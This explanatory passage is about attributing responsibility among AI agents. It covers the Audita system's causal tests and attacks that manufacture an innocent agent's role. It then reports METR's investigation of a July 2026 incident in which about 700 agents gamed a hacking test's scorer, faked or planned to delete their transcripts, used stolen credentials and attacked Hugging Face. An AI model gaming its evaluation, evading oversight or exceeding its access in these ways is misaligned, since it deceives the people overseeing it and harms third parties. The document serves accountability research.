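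The researchers based most of their scenarios on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those accidents had two causes that were each enough to produce it. When several things went wrong, each was necessary for the accident. Cases where the but-for test fails, such as the two-hour delay, may therefore be rarer in practice than in philosophy. But 42 records is a small sample, and an investigator who finds one sufficient cause may not look for another.

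### Duties matter more than causes

In a further test, Du and Chen kept the causal facts of each incident the same and changed only the standard of duty. The finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of incidents.

One standard for the delivery agent might require every parcel to leave by 9:00, while another might require only reasonable care. An agent that left at 9:30 because it stopped to repair a damaged parcel would breach the first but perhaps not the second. Evidence about the storm or the bridge could not settle which standard applies. A drafter using a system like Audita would therefore need to work at least as hard on the list of duties as on the definition of cause.

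The test shows that two parties can accept all the same causal findings and still disagree about the verdict. The 69.8% figure varies with how different the alternative standards are, so it doesn't show what share of real disputes would depend on duty.

### Making an innocent agent the cause

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the agents exactly. If a company hosts the model and its outputs vary, the reruns provide only statistical evidence.
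- Agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, the system missed some of the responsibility but still blamed no innocent agent.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

Under these assumptions, tampering with the record has little effect. Forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record shifted the blame to an innocent agent in all 450 trials, but they did not change the verdict from the signed record. If someone deletes a message, the system reports a range of possible responsibility and identifies who wrote the missing message.

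An agent with a valid key can still arrange what causes an outcome. Suppose a malicious agent behaves normally unless the planner sends its usual message, in which case it issues a dangerous command and cites that message. If the command causes an accident, the planner is a true but-for cause with a degree of 1, because the accident would not have happened without its message. An accurate rerun would confirm this, even though the planner did nothing wrong.

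A second attack works by removing a danger. Suppose two vehicles are due to enter the same corridor, and either one alone would cause a collision. The attacker holds one vehicle back, so the collision now depends entirely on the innocent agent that sent the other. The attacker isn't a cause of the collision under the Halpern-Pearl definition.

In 600 simulated incidents, these attacks always raised the innocent agent's responsibility to 1 but never made the agent culpable, because culpability requires evidence that the agent itself breached a duty. If the designers have registered how each agent normally behaves, the system can also rerun the events with normal behaviour to identify the attacker who manufactured the innocent agent's role.

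A clause that depends on cause alone has a serious weakness, because the agent can make someone else a cause of its failures. Under "−4 unless the dispatcher caused it", a delivery agent could decide to leave late whenever the dispatcher sends its routine morning message. The dispatcher would then truly be a cause of every late parcel, and even perfect evidence would support the excuse. The wording "unless the dispatcher caused it by breaching a duty" would prevent this, because sending a routine message breaches no duty.

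### Honest errors

Du and Chen also prove a limit on what any auditor can conclude from the record. They call a standard of breach sound if it clears every agent that followed its duties, and complete if it condemns every agent whose wrong answer caused the harm. The standard may use only the agent's own messages and the information the agent had received, not the correct answer.

Suppose an agent follows all its duties, reasons consistently, and still gives a wrong answer that causes harm. No standard can be both sound and complete where such honest errors can occur, because soundness requires clearing the agent and completeness requires condemning it.

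The contradiction follows almost immediately from the definitions. A second part of the proof is more informative about how hard the problem is. If a standard condemned all the harmful wrong answers and no right ones, anyone could use it to check whether a given answer was correct, so building it would be at least as hard as checking the original task.

An overseer who doesn't know the right answers has to choose which kind of mistake to accept. Negligence law excuses honest errors, and Du and Chen follow that rule. But in training, an agent that never loses points for honest errors has no incentive to make fewer of them, unless some other part of its reward depends on being right.

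### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 is a much harder test than any of these simulations. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated, had communicated on a message board they set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack.

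The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent retrieves a piece of data called a flag to prove that it has broken into a program. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit these flags, because they believed the scorer, which they called "STRICT_CAUSAL", would read their transcripts and reject any flag that an agent hadn't obtained through the intended weakness.

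The agents believed they were working under a carve-out clause that gave them credit for the flag unless they had got it by the wrong means. They tried to defeat the test of causation by researching ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. They also sometimes warned newcomers not to look at a generated flag, because seeing it would spoil their record. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents feared.

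This is the clearest evidence so far that agents will try to arrange a finding about causes. But many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible by the intended method, so an honest attempt would have earned them nothing. Agents with a realistic chance of succeeding honestly might have behaved differently.

Working out each agent's part in the attack is much harder than describing the attack as a whole. Under the but-for test, probably almost no agent counts as a cause, because 699 agents could presumably have done what 700 did. Assigning each agent a degree of responsibility avoids that result, but requires knowing how many agents were needed. If 100 equal participants would have been enough, each of the 700 has a degree of responsibility of 1/601.

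Some agents also had more influence than others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that founded the board handed its work to a successor with more resources when its computing budget ran low. The successor coordinated the others and, during its active periods, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents passed its assignments on, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Yet even the founder and its successor may not have been necessary, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, and many were already working on the projects that the successor assigned.

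Audita could not have settled the matter, because the incident violated all three of its assumptions:

- Investigators couldn't rerun the events. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and METR could not query it, according to passages that commenters quote under the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.
- The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that nobody had intended as a channel. METR's data left out a small part of their communication.
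- At least one agent used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, so a signature would not have been certain proof of authorship.

There would also have been too many agents for an exact search. Audita's took 62 seconds with 14 possible causes, and the time roughly doubles with each one added. At that rate, 40 possible causes would take more than a century. Investigators could treat groups of agents as single causes, but they would then be choosing the variables after the event.

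The record was not fully reliable. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked passages, in which an agent had run a different command from the one shown. All the faking METR saw was small-scale, so it probably doesn't affect the main findings.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the AI that summarised the transcript did not make the deception clear. METR found no evidence that the omission was intentional, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it mostly used for analysis, had played a minor part in the incident.

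What each agent did is easier to establish than how much it affected the outcome. A transcript can show that an agent recognised the attack as outside its task and joined anyway, and an overseer could penalise that without estimating its effect. Giving each agent a single label can still mislead. According to one commenter, the agent that vetoed a plan to deceive people had also found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded a malicious dataset.

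A claim against OpenAI doesn't require dividing responsibility among 700 agents, because OpenAI ran them all. California's suit, for example, concerns OpenAI's conduct.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. The investigators would ask what motives lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Developers can study what tends to cause such behaviour by running new agents under different conditions. But how much one particular agent contributed in July is a question about a single event, and nobody can rerun that event while the main model remains inaccessible.
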